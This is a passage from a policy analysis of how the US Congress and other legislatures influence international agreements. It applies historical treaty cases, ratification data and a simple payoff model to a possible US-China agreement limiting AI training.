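| Senate observers, from 1985 | The Senate could, but the group could not | None fixed in advance | No clear effect |
| Commons vote, January 2019 | Yes, but MPs had also opposed leaving without a deal | Replace the backstop | Assurances in March, replacement in October |
| European Parliament, February 2010 | Yes | Limits on data transfers, and access to courts | New safeguards within five months |
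| Iran review law, May 2015 | Only with two-thirds of both houses | None in the law | No clear effect |

The European Parliament's timing helped it. The interim deal it rejected was meant to last nine months, and both sides already expected to negotiate again. British MPs stated their demand after the EU's other 27 governments had endorsed a finished text, and only two months before Britain was due to leave.

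American negotiators could also give the European Parliament some of what it wanted, such as a European monitor at the Treasury, without going to Congress. They resisted judicial review, which would have required Congress to change American law. In AI talks, senators might similarly persuade China to accept equal numbers of inspections in each country, but they would be much less likely to persuade it to let inspectors into its military data centres.

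A threat also has to come from people who can carry it out. Senator Steve Symms warned President Ronald Reagan in a letter that no new arms treaty could win a two-thirds vote in the Senate until the Soviet Union stopped violating existing ones (Symms 1985). Less than three years later, 93 senators approved the INF Treaty, even though the US government was still accusing the Soviet Union of violations. The Round Robin of 1919 was more convincing because it had enough signatures to defeat a treaty.

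Senators also can't threaten to withhold consent from a non-binding commitment, which Trump's "joint guardrails" may turn out to be. To stop one, Congress would have to pass a bill with enough votes to override a veto.

### Secrecy, leaks and delay

Legislators can't give useful advice without seeing what the negotiators are discussing, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely. During the New START debate, Republican senators asked for the negotiating record, which included draft texts and notes of conversations between the delegations. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that sharing it could delay approval and harm later diplomacy. Withholding a record can also damage trust. The Reagan administration had cited the classified record of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to reinterpret limits that the Senate had approved, so senators reviewing the INF Treaty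 wanted a detailed history of its negotiation, according to Time. One compromise is to give a small group access to secrets, as with the observers of 1985. Drafts of an AI agreement could be just as sensitive if they revealed how each country would detect a hidden data centre.

Officials' public statements to their own legislators can also increase opposition to an agreement abroad. In 2009 Iran agreed in Geneva to send much of its enriched uranium out of the country in return for reactor fuel. Western officials, speaking mainly to audiences at home, claimed that this would significantly weaken Iran's nuclear capability. Hurst found that these claims increased opposition in Iran, which soon backed away from the deal. If an American official assured a Senate hearing that a training limit would keep China behind, that could increase opposition in Beijing in the same way.

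Delay is easier to measure. The European Parliament's rejection interrupted American access to the bank data for about six months, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament set to approve Swift II agreement* (2010). The Iran law doubled the review from 30 days to 60 if the president submitted the agreement between 10 July and 7 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Procedures in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015). This was apparently so that the summer recess would not use up Congress's time. Al-Monitor (2015) reported that negotiators therefore hoped to finish by 9 July, but they missed the date, and Secretary of State John Kerry insisted that "we will not be rushed". Iran could see from the law exactly when further delay would become worse for the Americans. Congress could avoid giving China the same advantage by giving an AI agreement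 the same review period whenever the president submits it.

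## Should domestic AI law come before an agreement?

Legislators can observe talks or threaten to reject a text only if another country is willing to negotiate, but Congress can limit American AI companies by statute whether or not China has agreed to anything. Supporters of legislating first expect a domestic limit to make an agreement easier to reach, while opponents expect China to take advantage of it. The case for legislating first depends largely on whether the limit would be worth having even if China never adopted one.

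### The dispute in 2026

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said in a speech on 15 September that passing guardrails now, before any agreement, was "the best way to show we are serious about getting to a deal" (Common Dreams, 2026). He also expected American safeguards to slow Chinese developers, whose models currently benefit from American technology. At the same event, Senator Bernie Sanders said that the United States could not solve the problem alone and called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty.

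Eight days later, seventeen Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking him to seek a formal agreement with Xi on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models, and to consider a mutual pause. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted Congress and the companies to keep working on domestic safeguards in the meantime. This position is more modest than Casar's because it requires only that domestic rules not harm the talks, not that they help them.

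Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). In the same speech he promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). He had already called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, has argued that heavy regulation would help China win. The think tank ITIF (2026) opposes a ban for reasons largely unrelated to China, such as the medical and scientific advances it might delay.

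Opponents also doubt that anyone could check whether China was complying. This objection is stronger against a treaty than against a domestic law, because the United States can inspect its own companies. It counts against legislating first only to the extent that the law is meant to lead to a deal.

In practice, the administration is less hostile to controls than Trump's speeches suggest. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes a de facto licensing system in which officials use export controls to decide who may have access to the most capable American models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House group has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Because a president can relax such controls at will, while a statute would remain until Congress repealed it,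 China could infer more about future American policy from a statute.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to their release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

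The ban would cover much more than superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in September that existing models can automate research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

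The bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work with the State Department on this. But according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, neither the ban nor the pause depends on what other countries do. The pause ends when the American regulator is ready, whether or not Chinese companies ever stop training.

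Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He answered by criticising voluntary commitments, which he said no other industry relies on in this way. His argument supports regulating American companies, but it doesn't address what Chinese companies would do during the pause.

The bill's instruction to seek agreements would have about as much force as a resolution, but its ban would apply even if the president refused to negotiate. The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described it as unlikely to pass in September, when Republicans controlled Congress, and Trump could still veto it after Democrats take over in January.

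### What the other bills would ask of other countries

The three main frontier AI bills in Congress in early December are domestic. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the powers that Hashim and colleagues describe in these bills depends on China or on an agreement. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that an earlier draft of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, had a part on international cooperation. Its aims included American leadership on technical standards, which differs greatly from a limit shared with China. A separate Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, has a section on forming coalitions with other governments to align standards.

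One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, could still matter a good deal for an agreement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing centre, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources, including computing power, they use to develop them. If the two countries agreed on a compute threshold, American officials might therefore already have the authority to apply it.

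Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley would begin with negotiations. Their proposal directs the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding, verifiable safeguards with China and to update Congress every month, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. It would also remove legal barriers that prevent American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with their Chinese counterparts. This could help even if the president ignored the direction to negotiate.

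The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would immediately stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed a set of safeguards. It would also bar exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, though the moratorium itself would not depend on what other countries do.

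The condition would be very hard to meet, because the laws it requires must ensure that the government reviews AI products before release, that workers share in the gains, that communities can reject a data centre and that building one creates union jobs. China and the United States could each impose a strict limit on training and still fail this test, and the United States has not passed these laws either.

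### What a country gives away by going first

Suppose that when either of two countries limits AI training, it loses 3 units of benefit because its own companies progress more slowly, and the other gains 5 because it faces less danger and weaker competition.

| Who limits training | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| United States only | −3 | 5 |
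| China only | 5 | −3 |

The best argument for waiting is that if Congress passes a permanent limit first, American negotiators can no longer offer restraint in exchange for China's. Both countries do better with a joint limit than with none, but once the United States has limited itself, China gets a payoff of 5 and would drop to 2 by adopting its own limit.

This assumes that the American limit would stay whatever China did. If China expected Congress to repeal the limit within a year or two unless China adopted one too, it would expect to get 2 from then on if it followed and 0 if it didn't. An expiry date in the law would make repeal more believable, since the limit would end unless Congress voted to keep it.

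It also assumes that limiting training alone would leave the United States worse off. If the limit also prevents accidents in American data centres, and preventing them is worth 4 to the country, then limiting training alone is worth 1 to the United States and a joint limit is worth 6. Congress should then want the limit whatever China does. Passing it would not give up a bargaining chip, because China would not believe a threat to lift a limit that benefits the United States even if China does not limit training.

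Sanders and Casar appear to see superintelligence this way. In announcing the bill, Casar said that building it could endanger the lives of Americans, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. If he is right, a threat to build it unless China stops would be a threat to harm Americans too. Trump disagrees with them about diplomacy mainly because he puts the danger near zero and the value of the lead very high, so he sees only downsides in a limit that China doesn't share.

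Even on Casar's assumptions, the United States going first isn't enough to make China join, because China still gets a payoff of 5 by doing nothing and 2 by joining. China would need its own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI, or an inducement such as access to American chips. If Casar is right that American safeguards would also slow Chinese developers, China would gain less from staying out, but it would still avoid the losses from imposing its own limit.

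The good-faith argument is more persuasive when China wants a deal but doubts that the United States would carry it out. A law already in force would reassure China more than a resolution would, because companies would already be paying to comply with it. But if Congress passed the law over Trump's veto, China would also learn that the American president opposed it.

Domestic law can also make the later vote easier, because an agreement at the same threshold would mainly add a limit on Chinese companies. Even a senator who opposed the domestic law might then vote for the agreement.

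### Three American laws that came first

The clearest example of this concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced the ozone-destroying chemicals phased out under the Montreal Protocol but that strongly warm the climate. In October 2016, governments agreed to phase down HFCs through the Kigali Amendment to the protocol. Trump did not send the amendment to the Senate during his first term, but in December 2020 he signed a spending package containing the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act. The act requires an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036, on nearly the same schedule that the amendment set for most rich countries.

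On 21 September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, five more than it needed, with 21 Republicans in favour. American companies already had to make the HFC cuts, so rejecting the amendment would have saved them very little. They might also have lost exports, because from 2033 the amendment's members must stop trading HFCs with countries outside it.

The HFC law probably removed a hurdle to the amendment, although the same industry support might have been enough without it. American manufacturers wanted both the law and the amendment because they had substitutes to sell. The heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, but a company that stops a large training run has no substitute product to sell.

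Governments had settled the Kigali Amendment's terms four years before Congress acted, so the case can't show whether passing a domestic law first weakens a negotiator. China formally accepted the amendment in June 2021, six months after the American law. That order fits Casar's argument, but China had helped negotiate the amendment and also had climate diplomacy with Europe to consider.

Existing U.S. law removed the need for Congress to vote on the Minamata Convention, a treaty to reduce mercury pollution. In November 2013, the United States became the first country to join. The Obama administration did not ask the Senate for consent because it judged that existing statutes were enough to carry out the treaty. Congress had banned most exports of elemental mercury in 2008, before governments agreed to negotiate the treaty.

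If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, a president might similarly claim that this domestic law allowed the United States to join a limit on training without another vote, or even without Congress seeing the agreement. Members who wanted a say over any agreement with China would be wise to write that requirement into the act.

The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 is a cautionary example of a law meant to be temporary. Governments had been negotiating a treaty on the law of the sea since 1973, but American companies wanted to mine metal-rich lumps on the ocean floor without waiting for it. The act let them apply for exploration licences at once and for permits to mine from 1988. Congress described it as an interim measure until a treaty took effect for the United States.

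The treaty, finished in 1982, put seabed mining under an international authority, and President Ronald Reagan refused to sign it. Governments rewrote its mining rules in 1994, largely to meet American objections, but the full Senate has never voted on the treaty. The interim law is still in force after 46 years. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it.

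The seabed law gave American companies a legal way to mine without the treaty, which made it easier for the United States to stay out, though the law did not cause Reagan's objections. The Sanders-Casar ban would have the opposite effect, because American developers under a ban would have strong reason to want China to accept one too. A licensing law for AI could have either effect. If the regulator approved nearly every model, companies would have the legal certainty they wanted and little reason to support an agreement.

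### Laws that wait for other countries

Congress could also pass a limit that takes effect only when named countries adopt equivalent ones. Some heads of AI companies have expressed roughly this position. According to the findings in Sanders's data-centre bill, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

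In the table above, a conditional law changes China's choice. The American limit applies only if China adopts one too, so China gets 2 if it adopts a limit and 0 if it doesn't. Congress can therefore vote in advance without giving up its leverage.

The European Union tried something similar on climate change. Its 2009 legislation required a 20% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and prepared for a 30% cut under an international agreement. The EU offered the larger cut if other developed countries made comparable efforts, but it never moved to 30%. It was free to decide that others' efforts were not comparable, and other governments had little reason to change their own plans in return for another ten percentage points of European cuts.

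A law can also take effect immediately and lapse if other countries don't follow. The Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998 lifted the American test ban under a 1992 law, but the United States did not resume testing. Such a clause allows a government to resume the banned activity but doesn't require it to, so China might doubt that Washington would restart large training runs.

The HFC law applies a narrower condition. From 2033, American companies may not export the gases to countries that the Environmental Protection Agency judges to lack similar rules or commitments, but the American cuts go ahead regardless. This approach suits a limit worth having even if other countries don't adopt it, because it adds pressure on them without delaying the benefits at home.

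If Congress chose the fully conditional version for AI, companies would be barred from starting training runs above 10²⁸ calculations only once China had an equivalent limit in force. If China's law likewise waited for the American limit, neither limit would ever take effect. Congress could avoid this by counting a Chinese law as equivalent if its only unmet condition was that the American limit be in force, and by having both limits take effect on the same date.

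Congress would also have to decide which countries to name. China is the obvious one, but a company might move a large training run to a third country with enough chips. If the list were longer, though, any government on it could keep the limit from ever taking effect. Legislators elsewhere may act for their own reasons. In Britain, for example, a bill would also ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

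Before the American limit took effect, somebody would have to establish several facts about China:

- It had adopted a binding rule and not just announced a policy.
- The rule limited training. China already reviews AI systems before release to control what they generate, and MacCarthy thinks it could easily adapt this system to safety. But a company could pass such a review and keep a far more powerful model for internal use.
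- The rule covered military and state laboratories, as well as Chinese companies' data centres abroad.
- Developers were obeying it.

American officials could check much of the first two points from published rules. To check the others, they would need chip inventories, power records and probably inspections, which China is unlikely to allow without an agreement. A conditional law therefore can't replace negotiations over verification. Congress could start the limit once China adopted the rule and check compliance afterwards, but American companies would then carry the risk of Chinese cheating from the first day.

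In the example, cheating is worse for China than complying only if the chance of getting caught is above 60%. China gets 2 if it complies. If it secretly keeps training while the United States holds back, it gets 5, or 0 if inspectors catch it quickly and the American limit lapses. At exactly 60%, cheating is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average, the same as complying. If inspectors took a year to discover the cheating, China would keep some of the gain, so the chance of catching it would have to be higher.

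Counting another country's chips is difficult. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes tracking chips and monitoring their use, because the parties don't trust each other. But in early December members of Congress were still questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that may have reached China through a customer. A US certification that China was complying would be weak if officials couldn't account for American-made chips, let alone Chinese ones. An essay in Persuasion warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and argues for pursuing a domestic ban and an agreement at the same time.

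Someone must also decide whether the condition has been met. If the law leaves this to the president, one who opposes limits can refuse to certify that China has acted, and one who wants a diplomatic success can certify it on weak evidence. Congress required a presidential certification before nuclear exports to China, and no president supplied one for more than 12 years. Congress could set a deadline and have technical experts publish their findings first, so that a president who disagreed would have to explain why. The experts would need an agreed way to compare American and Chinese limits. Liccardo and Kiley's bill would authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop common standards for testing and verification, and this work could start before either country had passed a limit.

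## What happens when the vote comes last or is avoided?

Conditional laws are unusual, and legislatures normally vote last, on a finished text. This has advantages, but in the United States it lets a few senators, sometimes just one, delay a treaty for years. Presidents have increasingly turned to agreements that need no vote, and these are easier for a later president to abandon.

### The case for waiting for a text

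Legislators who vote after negotiation can judge the actual terms. Many senators would say no if asked beforehand whether Chinese inspectors should enter American data centres. Some of them might accept a finished agreement that also let American inspectors into Chinese data centres, because they could see what the United States was getting in return.

Negotiators also have more freedom to trade concessions when the vote comes last. Suppose the American delegation cares most about inspections and the Chinese delegation cares most about the compute threshold. The Americans could accept a higher threshold in return for more frequent inspections, but not if Congress had fixed both in advance. Waiting also keeps the other country from learning how much the Senate would concede.

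The final vote is often a plain yes or no. The European Parliament can approve or reject an agreement but can't amend it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges towards landmark digital trade pact with South Korea*. The US Senate can also attach reservations.

The main drawback of voting last is that negotiators learn of a rejection only after they have made their concessions, as in the earlier example with two possible deals. That example assumed that the legislature would vote.

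### How long approval takes

The table gives the time from signature to approval by the Senate, or by both houses for the agreement with Colombia, rounded to the nearest month.

| Agreement | Signed | Approved | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | June 1945 | July 1945 | 1 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | May 1972 | August 1972 | 2 |
| North Atlantic Treaty | April 1949 | July 1949 | 4 |
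| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | March 1988 | 6 |
| START | July 1991 | October 1992 | 14 |
| Trade agreement with Colombia | November 2006 | October 2011 | 59 |
| Tax treaty with Chile | February 2010 | June 2023 | 161 |

The treaty with Chile, which reduces double taxation, had broad support. The Senate approved it by 95 votes to 2, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States and Chile*, and the Foreign Relations Committee had endorsed it four times, under both parties, almost unanimously. *The Senate Provides Its Advice and Consent to Ratification* (2023) attributes the delay mainly to Senator Rand Paul, who had opposed every tax treaty since joining the Senate in 2011 because he objected to governments exchanging tax information. Without his consent, the Senate would have had to spend scarce time on procedural votes, which successive majority leaders were reluctant to do.

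Meanwhile, Congress rewrote American tax law in 2017, so the treaty no longer fitted it. The Senate added two reservations to fix this, and Chile's Congress, which had approved the treaty in 2015, had to approve it again. The Senate finally acted because of lithium, a metal used in batteries. Chile supplies 40% of American lithium imports, and senators worried about losing ground to Chinese companies there.

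Some treaties have taken even longer. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. Both governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit in the meantime, so a treaty can have some effect before anyone ratifies it.

Haftel and Thompson (2013), in *Delayed ratification*, studied delay in 2,595 bilateral investment treaties that 176 states signed between 1959 and 2007. These treaties protect companies that invest abroad, and their terms are so similar that they are useful for comparison. About half took effect within two years of signature, but almost a quarter were still not in force at the end of 2007, according to a summary of the study in UNCTAD's *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*.

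Haftel and Thompson scored each country's approval rules from 0 to 3. A country got 0 if its legislature had no vote, 1 if one house had to approve by a simple majority, 2 if both houses did, and 3 if the rules required a larger majority. Each treaty received the higher of its two countries' scores. Haftel and Thompson then estimated how likely a treaty was to take effect at a given time if it hadn't already.

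Treaties with higher scores tended to take longer to take effect. The model predicted that almost all treaties with a score of 0 would take effect within five years, but only about half of those with a score of 2. A treaty between the United States and China would score 3 because of the Senate's two-thirds rule. Treaties also tended to take effect sooner between countries that voted alike at the United Nations, which is another reason to expect a slow process between the two.

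Governments sometimes sign treaties they can't ratify, even though they can often foresee obstacles at home. Haftel and Thompson argue that governments are more likely to misjudge an unpredictable political system. They found that democracies approved treaties faster, as did countries that had ratified most of their earlier ones. In 1992, for example, the United States and Russia signed an investment treaty that the Senate soon approved but the Russian parliament never did. A State Department official complained that the parliament's concerns had been "impossible to anticipate".

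Few governments report their own ratification dates, so the study measures when both countries had finished ratifying. It therefore can't always distinguish a slow legislature from a government that has lost interest. Some leaders may also value signing a treaty even if it is never ratified. Brazil signed 14 of these treaties in the 1990s and ratified none, and Haftel and Thompson think one motive was to make the debate at home friendlier to foreign investment. Investment treaties also get little public attention, so the figures may not apply to an AI agreement, which would get a great deal.

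### A treaty that never reached a vote

The Senate rarely votes a treaty down, though it rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999. More often, a treaty that lacks enough support never gets a vote. The best-known example is the Law of the Sea Convention, which sets rules for navigation, fishing and mining at sea.

The United States signed the convention's rewritten mining rules on 29 July 1994, a day after governments adopted them, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007). President Bill Clinton sent the convention to the Senate that October. It had no chance while Jesse Helms, who objected to most multilateral treaties, was the committee's leading Republican, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservative Opposition Leaves U.N. Accord in Dry Dock*.

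After Helms retired, the committee approved the convention in February 2004 by 19 votes to 0. Its chairman, Richard Lugar, also a Republican, recalled that in more than four months the committee received one message against the convention, from a private individual, and that every major ocean industry lobbied for it (Lugar 2012). But the majority leader, Bill Frist, declined to bring it to the floor. By then, conservative groups were asking hundreds of thousands of activists to write to their senators.

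Opposition had grown by 2007, when the committee voted again, 17 to 4. Republican leaders, hoping to put off a floor vote, began collecting signatures from 34 senators, enough to block the convention (The Washington Times, 2007). The committee held new hearings in 2012. On 16 July two more Republicans declared their opposition, bringing the total to 34, according to IVN's *Law of the Sea Boarded by Parliamentary Pirates* (2012). By then the convention had more than 160 members, according to Weiss's *Senate Panel Takes Up Law of Sea Treaty*. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's web page for the treaty still dates the committee's last action to June 2012.

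The committee's unanimous support suggests that the convention might have passed in 2004, but the campaign against it had only just begun. Delay clearly helped the opponents, who had time to organise and never had to win a vote. Their list of 34 names had much the same effect as the Round Robin of 1919, but it came 18 years after the United States signed the terms.

The United States has managed fairly well with this outcome because it accepts most of the convention's navigation rules as customary law. No comparable custom supports a limit on AI training. If a treaty with such a limit stalled in the Senate, American companies would have little reason to follow it, and Chinese companies would probably not follow it either.

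### Voting on an agreement already in use

The European Union can reduce the delay from a slow vote by applying an agreement provisionally, before its legislators have approved it. It is doing this for its agreement with Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, which are members of the trade bloc Mercosur.

Negotiations on the EU-Mercosur agreement began in 1999. Many European farmers oppose the result because they fear cheaper imports. The negotiators produced a broad partnership agreement and an interim agreement, which contains essentially the same trade terms and will lapse once the partnership agreement takes effect. EU governments authorised the signing and provisional application of the interim agreement on 9 January 2026. Later that month, the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the texts were compatible with the EU's treaties.

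The interim agreement has nevertheless applied since 1 May. Poland asked the court to suspend it, arguing among other things that it would harm farmers and consumers. The court refused on 29 September because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026). Poland's main case continues. The deal still needs approval from the European Parliament and national parliaments, as Sada El-Balad's *محكمة العدل الأوروبية ترفض طلب بولندا لتعليق اتفاقية التجارة الحرة* reports.

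In early December 2026, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said he expected the court's opinion in 2027 and no surprises in it. He also said that the impressive first results of provisional application would make ratification easier, according to Cuarto Poder's *Esperan fallo sobre acuerdo con Mercosur*. He is probably right that ratification will be easier, because by the time members of the European Parliament vote, exporters will have had a year or more of lower tariffs, which a rejection would take away. For the same reason, critics can fairly complain that the final vote has become less free.

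Similarly, the EU's agreement with Britain on Gibraltar already applies provisionally, and border controls ended on 15 July. The European Parliament expects to vote on the agreement on 16 December, according to the Gibraltar Chronicle's *European Parliament edges closer to treaty ratification*. Parliament could still reject it. In 2010, it rejected the bank-data agreement ten days after that agreement came into force.

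The United States and China could apply an AI agreement provisionally too, since international law allows it. But a president could apply only the parts that existing American law permitted. Without a statute on inspections or training limits, those parts might include little more than exchanging information.

### How American presidents avoid the vote

Presidents conclude nearly all American agreements outside the treaty procedure. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, counted 7,966 agreements between 1982 and 2012. Only 5% of them, and 1% of defence agreements, were treaties in the American sense. Most of the non-treaty agreements were based on a law that Congress had already passed, so avoiding the treaty procedure doesn't always mean avoiding Congress.

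*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) shows that the number of binding agreements of both kinds has fallen.

| President | Treaties sent to the Senate each year | Executive agreements signed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | About 23 | 257 |
| George W. Bush | About 12 | 230 |
| Barack Obama | About 5 | 148 |

Donald Trump sent the Senate only five treaties in his first three and a half years. Non-binding commitments have become more common. No central record of them existed, so Bradley and colleagues collected more than 3,000 from public documents and from requests to over 20 federal agencies. Non-binding commitments had begun to outnumber binding agreements by 2016, the last year for which they could compare the two. Their collection is incomplete, so the true number is higher. The Defense Department alone found 6,000 documents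 that might qualify but had released only several hundred.

The main attraction of a non-binding commitment is that the executive can make one on almost any subject without asking Congress. When a House committee asked in 2015 why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Officials also use these commitments to test a relationship. One Justice Department official called them "trust-building exercises" and said the department tended to use them with countries such as China and Russia before any binding agreement.

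The drawback of avoiding a vote is that other governments have less reason to rely on the agreement. In arms talks with George W. Bush, Vladimir Putin insisted on a binding treaty partly to make sure that the United States was committed. The two sides may also disagree about whether an agreement is binding. The United States considered the Iran deal non-binding, while Iran insisted it was binding.

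In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached a non-binding agreement on cybersecurity, which the White House announced in a fact sheet. Bradley and colleagues note that neither government has published the underlying text. When a senior official at the US National Security Agency said three years later that China was well outside the agreement's terms, outsiders could not check the accusation against the wording.

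Congress might not see a similar understanding on AI either. A 2022 law requires the executive to report significant non-binding commitments to Congress, but it exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. If Trump and Xi wrote down their understanding about human control of military operations, officials might claim that exemption.

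### Why the Paris Agreement uses "should"

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is partly binding, and its negotiators chose the wording with the Senate in mind. When the Senate approved the framework convention on climate change in 1992, its Foreign Relations Committee recorded that any later agreement on binding targets and timetables would also need the Senate's consent. After the Byrd-Hagel resolution and Kyoto, the Obama administration had no hope of winning 67 votes for such an agreement.

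The agreement therefore requires each country to prepare a national target, submit it and report on its progress. No country has a legal duty to meet its target, as the State Department assured the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in 2016. The administration believed the 1992 convention and existing law allowed it to accept the procedural duties.

This plan nearly failed on the last day of the conference, because the final draft stated that developed countries "shall" take the lead with targets covering their whole economies. "Shall" creates a legal duty, and the American delegation told the French hosts that the United States could not join on those terms. The conference secretariat then read out a list of technical corrections, one of which changed the word to "should", and the delegates adopted the agreement. The Senate was one reason the agreement took this form, and another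 was that China and India didn't want binding targets for themselves.

Obama relied on regulations under older statutes to meet the American target. He had similar authority for the Iran deal, because Congress had allowed the president to waive many of the sanctions. In both cases he could act without a new law, and a successor could reverse his actions the same way.

An AI agreement could follow the same pattern. The two countries might bind themselves to report their largest training runs, but say only that they "should" keep those runs below 10²⁸ calculations. A president could probably join this agreement more easily than one with a binding limit, although companies would still have to be legally required to supply the reports. But if one country exceeded the limit, the other could not accuse it of breaking the law.

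### Do agreements last longer after a vote?

Trump withdrew the United States from both of Obama's agreements. He announced the exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but the agreement's notice rules delayed it until November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump later withdrew again. Trump left the Iran deal in May 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

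Presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved by large majorities. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it restricted the missile defences he wanted to build. Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it, and also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

| Agreement | Vote in Congress | Period of US participation | Changes of party in the White House it survived |
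|---|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal | Opponents failed to block it | July 2015 to May 2018 | None |
| Paris Agreement, first time | None | November 2016 to November 2020 | None |
| Paris Agreement, second time | None | February 2021 to January 2026 | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Senate, 88–2 | October 1972 to June 2002 | Three |
| INF Treaty | Senate, 93–5 | June 1988 to August 2019 | Three |

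When Congress had not approved an agreement, the next president from the other party withdrew from it. Presidents from both parties kept the two approved treaties for about three decades, until the United States withdrew because of new weapons or alleged cheating.

Nyarko's larger sample also shows treaties lasting longer than executive agreements. The estimated chance that a typical agreement would go out of force during the period studied was 15% for a treaty and 50% for an executive agreement. The difference remained after Nyarko allowed for the subject, the partner country, the president and the president's support in the Senate. The data don't separate executive agreements that Congress authorised from sole executive agreements, which the president makes alone. To check whether short-lived sole executive agreements explained the gap, Nyarko removed the shortest-lived 10% of all executive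 agreements, and treaties still lasted longer.

The vote itself may not make the difference. Nyarko argues that presidents spend the effort needed to win 67 votes only on promises they take seriously, so choosing a treaty shows other countries how committed the president is. It also shows that the other political party agrees. Both arms treaties had support from Republicans and Democrats before the Senate voted. Most Republicans opposed the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal from the start, so Obama could choose only between a fragile agreement and none.

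The Senate's consent doesn't give an agreement much legal protection against withdrawal either. The Constitution doesn't mention how the United States leaves a treaty, and presidents have long done so alone. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. In January 2026, Trump ordered officials to withdraw from the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. Congress can try to prevent this, as it did in December 2023 with a statute that forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. No court has tested that statute.

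Some non-binding commitments have lasted longer than most treaties. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China set out principles for their relations, and both governments still cite it. The Helsinki Accords of 1975 led to a permanent security organisation for Europe. Neither agreement required the United States to give up anything as valuable as a lead in AI, and presidents of both parties found them useful.

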